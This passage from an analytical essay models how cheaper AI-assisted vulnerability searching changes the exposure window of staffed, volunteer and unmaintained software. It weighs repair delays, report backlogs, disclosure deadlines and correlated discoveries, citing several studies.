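The first term in the long bracket is the wait for friendly finders, which shrinks as searching gets cheaper. The last term, the extra chance that attackers find the flaw while users wait for the fix, grows. The sum is smallest when these two terms are equal, at *kd* = √2/*L*. Friendly discovery then takes *L*/√2, or about 0.7 of the repair delay. If searching gets cheaper still, the window lengthens towards *L*, because both sides find the flaw almost immediately and attackers can use it throughout the repair.

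Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted the reverse order, with attackers gaining first. Their model covers a single round of searching, and a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. They suspected that more rounds would not change the pattern, but a repair delay does change it.

### Three kinds of software

The next table applies the formula, with illustrative inputs, to a vendor with paid staff, a volunteer project and software that nobody repairs. For the unrepaired software, no friendly discovery ends the window, so it runs from the attackers' discovery to the end of a five-year period, and *W* = 5 − (1 − e<sup>−5*a*</sup>)/*a*.

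| Software | *d* | *a* | *L* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed vendor | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 years | 70 days | 11 days | 11 days | 30 days |
| Volunteer project | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 year | 202 days | 81 days | 223 days | 349 days |
| Nobody repairs it | – | 0.01 | – | 45 days | 389 days | 1,462 days | 1,789 days |

The vendor's exposure window shrinks until searching is about 28 times cheaper, when it reaches roughly eight days. The volunteer project's window is shortest, at about 79 days, after only a sevenfold fall in cost, and by *k* = 100 it is longer than before costs fell. For software that is never repaired, every fall in cost increases exposure.

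The first two rows count every day until the fix, even for a flaw that would otherwise have stayed hidden for 15 years. Many programs don't last that long. The third row counts only the first five years, which lowers the *k* = 1 figures to 51 days for the vendor and 57 for the volunteer project and hardly changes the other columns. The vendor still gains a lot, but the volunteer project's figure now rises from 57 days to 81, so cheaper searching hurts it from the start.

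### How realistic the inputs are

The volunteer project's *d* of 0.2 is close to what Rescorla's pooled curve implies for software in general before AI. The vendor's *d* is 0.5, on the assumption that paid staff and a bounty programme make discovery two and a half times as fast as in the volunteer project.

No study has observed how often attackers secretly find a flaw, so *a* is a guess. In both rows it is a tenth of *d*, so attackers come first for one flaw in eleven. VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 suggest a far smaller share, since attackers had used only 116 of some 35,000 published flaws by the day their CVE records came out. Those counts miss flaws that careful spies used undetected, and many of the 35,000 would not interest an attacker. If *a* were a tenth as large, the vendor's window at *k* = 10 would be about one day instead of eleven. But the turning point would barely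 move, because it depends on *d* and *L*.

The repair delay has better evidence behind it. The vendor's 0.1 years is 37 days, slightly less than Verizon's median of 43 days for a full fix. The volunteer project's one year is about right for network appliances but too long for a project like curl, where writing, releasing and installing a fix added up to about 71 days. With a delay of 73 days, the volunteer project's windows would be 173, 25, 20 and 57 days, much closer to the vendor's, so most of the difference between the first two rows comes from *L*.

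Giving every flaw the same delay also understates the exposure of slow projects. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) found heavy-tailed repair times, in which a few repairs take extremely long, in a public collection of more than 4,000 OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities. Suppose nine in ten of the volunteer project's repairs take six months and the tenth takes five and a half years. The average is still one year, but the window at *k* = 10 rises from 81 days to 129.

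### If defenders get the cheaper search first

Attackers may get a new model later than defenders, since open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about half a year. The next table shows the window after a tenfold fall in search cost under three assumptions about attackers.

| When attackers get the tenfold fall | Staffed vendor | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as defenders | 11 days | 81 days |
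| Six months later | 2 days | 45 days |
| Never | 1 day | 9 days |

For the vendor, a six-month lead is nearly as good as a permanent one. Its friendly finders discover 92 per cent of flaws in that time, and most users have the fix within a few weeks. The volunteer project gets about half the possible benefit. Its finders discover 63 per cent of the flaws in six months, but none of the fixes has reached its users by the time the attackers catch up.

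*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also finds that a head start matters more than better tools for everyone. In the paper's game, each side makes one attempt a week at its next step, such as finding the flaw, building an exploit or testing a patch. When both sides switch from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly change. Keeping the attacker on the previous model lowers the frequency to 0.26.

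The assumed success rates explain much of this. With GPT-4o, an attacker would need about 39 weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit, and a defender about 35 weeks to find it and release a fix. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 7 weeks and the defender 10. The attacker overtakes the defender partly because exploit-building improves most in the estimates. The rates are the weakest part of the study, because they come from GPT-5.1 role-playing five security experts who read benchmark results. In the game, the best policy for Mythos Preview is to withhold it from attackers for 24 weeks, which is close to the lead that defenders probably had.

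### Shorter repairs

At *k* = 100, cutting the volunteer project's repair delay from a year to 0.1 years reduces its window from 223 days to eight. If the delay stayed at a year, a further fall in search costs would only lengthen the window towards a year.

Installing fixes faster probably matters more than writing them faster. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled what happens when a flaw becomes public before a patch exists. They estimated the share of systems that attackers could exploit by multiplying the share without the patch by the chance that an exploit exists. With the patching and exploit data available then, that share peaked at 41 per cent after 55 days and was still 8.5 per cent after a year.

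Writing every patch instantly barely lowered that curve, because installation took 144 days on average. Installing patches five times faster lowered it a lot, even when attackers were assumed to build exploits instantly. The exploit data predate AI models that build exploits, so the version that assumes instant exploits is probably the better guide now.

### When reports pile up

So far the model has assumed that the repair delay stays the same however many flaws people find, which is unrealistic for a small team. Suppose a project used to confirm one vulnerability a week and can fix two. If searching becomes ten times faster, ten confirmed reports arrive each week and the backlog grows by eight. After 26 weeks, 208 flaws are waiting. At two fixes a week, a flaw reported then waits two years for its turn.

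Adding those two years to the volunteer project's delay makes *L* three years. Its window at *k* = 10 becomes 363 days instead of 81, longer than the 202 days it had before searching got cheaper.

In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) calls the point where this begins the critical acceleration factor. It is the number of repairs a team can make divided by the number of valid reports it received at the old speed, which is two in this example. Faghani also assumes that overloaded teams get worse at spotting urgent flaws. Without that assumption, a project could fix the dangerous flaws first and leave the trivial ones for years with little harm.

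Real figures vary around the example. curl's worst October week added about eight confirmed vulnerabilities, while its record release fixed 24 from about six weeks of work, or four a week. The gap between reports and fixes looks larger for Anthropic. Garrity found 2,096 vulnerabilities marked as reported to maintainers in early September. By 2 November maintainers had received about 3,000 more, roughly 14 for each new fix that Anthropic knew of, though many were too recent to have been fixed.

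A queue like this can clear if the flaws run out. Suppose the project has 500 findable flaws and the rate of new reports falls in proportion to the number left to find. The queue peaks at about 240 after a year and a half. It still takes nearly five years in all to clear, because the team has 500 fixes to make at two a week.

Checking reports before sending them saves work for the team fixing the flaws, which already has more than it can handle. If the careful preparation that Wolf and Cochran describe doubled the team's output to four fixes a week, 156 flaws would be waiting after 26 weeks, and the wait would be 39 weeks instead of 104. Timing matters too. In a replay of the OSS-Fuzz data, Yun and colleagues found that varying the rate of patching with the size of the backlog cut the average number of open vulnerabilities by more than 90 per cent without a larger total budget, although a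 volunteer can't easily move hours from a quiet month to a busy one.

An organisation that can't repair faster can still limit how far a break-in spreads. Faghani's abstract suggests that separating systems from each other can work better than faster repair, but the simulation results don't support this. When searching was eight times faster, doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, weakening the connections between systems by 60 per cent gave 0.83, and doing both gave 0.62. All the inputs are invented, so only the ranking of these options means much.

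### Publishing a flaw before users have the fix

A finder who sets a deadline may publish a flaw while users are still exposed. If publication comes *P* years after the report and *P* is shorter than *L*, attackers who didn't know about the flaw learn of it then. Until then, exposure is the same as with a repair delay of *P*. Afterwards, every user without the fix is exposed for the remaining *L* − *P* years. The new window is therefore *L* − *P* plus the old formula with *P* in place of *L*.

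| Publication, at *k* = 10 | Staffed vendor | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|
| Only after users have the fix | 11 days | 81 days |
| 90 days after the report | 11 days | 302 days |
| 30 days after the report | 16 days | 355 days |

A 90-day deadline does not affect the vendor, because its users have the fix after 37 days. For the volunteer project, publishing after 30 days adds 274 days to the window at *k* = 10 but only about three at *k* = 1,000, where attackers would know about the flaw anyway. Short deadlines therefore do less harm when flaws are easier to rediscover, which is Anthropic's argument for them.

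The table also assumes that a deadline doesn't make anyone work faster, though that is the main purpose of a deadline. At *k* = 10, a 30-day deadline would have to cut the whole repair delay from 365 days to about 91 to leave the volunteer project no worse off. A 90-day deadline would have to cut it to about 144.

Deadlines do seem to get vendors to release patches. According to Google Project Zero (2019), vendors had fixed 1,629 of the flaws it reported within 90 days and another 238 in a 14-day grace period, and only 60 became public without a patch. But its reports went mostly to large companies, and a flaw counted as fixed once a patch was available, even if users had not installed it. In 2025 Project Zero also began naming the affected product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without the technical details (Willis, 2025). In the model, this early notice would shorten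 *L* if companies that build on the product prepared for the update, but it could also raise *a* slightly because attackers would know where to look.

**An open-source fix can have the same effect as publishing the flaw.** Without any deadline, the window is about 328 days if the volunteers put a fix in their public code after 60 days and attackers can work out the flaw from it at once. Attackers may learn of some flaws even earlier, from the public clues InfoQ describes. The volunteer project's figures in the main table are best cases because they leave out anything attackers could learn from the fix.

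### What the model leaves out

Developers keep adding flaws. If the volunteer project adds 20 a year and each has an 81-day window of exposure, attackers know of four or five unfixed flaws at any time. Cheaper searching could reduce that number if developers used it to find and fix flaws in new code before releasing it.

Better tools also find flaws that nobody could find before. Such a flaw used to have a window of zero, so its exposure can only increase. Lohn and Jackson warn that defenders could keep facing new flaws for years if searchers become more inventive, not just faster.

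**Attackers' choice of targets.** The model assumes that attackers search everything at a rate proportional to *k*. Real attackers search only where they expect a profit, so for small programs such as the dentists' booking system, *a* can jump from almost nothing, and exposure then rises more than the model predicts. For well-defended products the opposite can happen, because fast enough discovery and recovery can make attackers give up, as in Majumdar and Chavan's game. Attackers may also concentrate on code that defenders rarely search, where *d* is lower than average.

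**Unequal harm.** Measuring exposure in days treats a day when one spy knows a flaw the same as a day when hundreds of criminals do. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same window but counts exploits, and assumes that attackers who use a flaw attract others. In its example, the number of attackers grows at a net rate of 0.15, defenders find flaws at a rate of 0.25, and a flaw is exploited 34 times on average before it is fixed. Doubling the AI-driven rates on both sides, including patching, raises attacker growth to 0.55 but discovery only to 0.5, so the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

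The result is infinite because a few flaws stay unfixed for a very long time while attackers keep multiplying, which they can't do forever with a limited number of machines. Growth also nearly quadruples only because attackers join twice as fast but leave at the old rate. Still, counting harm this way would make long windows look worse, and so widen the gap between the volunteer project and the vendor. Most of the flaws that curl now confirms are minor, which partly offsets this.

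**Correlated searches.** The two sides may not search independently, especially if they use the same models. The Linux kernel documentation says to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds complained in May about "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*.

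In laboratory tests, too, different searches find many of the same flaws, though no single search finds them all. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran the same scanning tool twice with each of 24 AI configurations, which together found 265 confirmed flaws. Only 38 of these, or 14 per cent, were found by only one model. The most productive configuration, which used the open-weight GLM-5.3, found 160. *HoF-Bench* (2026) found that models below the frontier, given repeated attempts, could rediscover most of a set of real flaws that AI had found earlier. The testers gave the models the files containing the flaws, which made the task easier than an attacker's search.

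If attackers and friendly finders always discovered a flaw at the same moment, the window would be exactly *L*. For the vendor that would be 37 days, shorter than its 70 days at the old search cost but longer than its 11 days after that cost falls tenfold. For the volunteer project it would be a full year, longer than any figure in its row. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that correlated discoveries favour the defender, which is true in their model because the defender needs no time to repair. When repair is slow, an attacker who finds a flaw on the same day as a friendly finder can use it for the whole delay.
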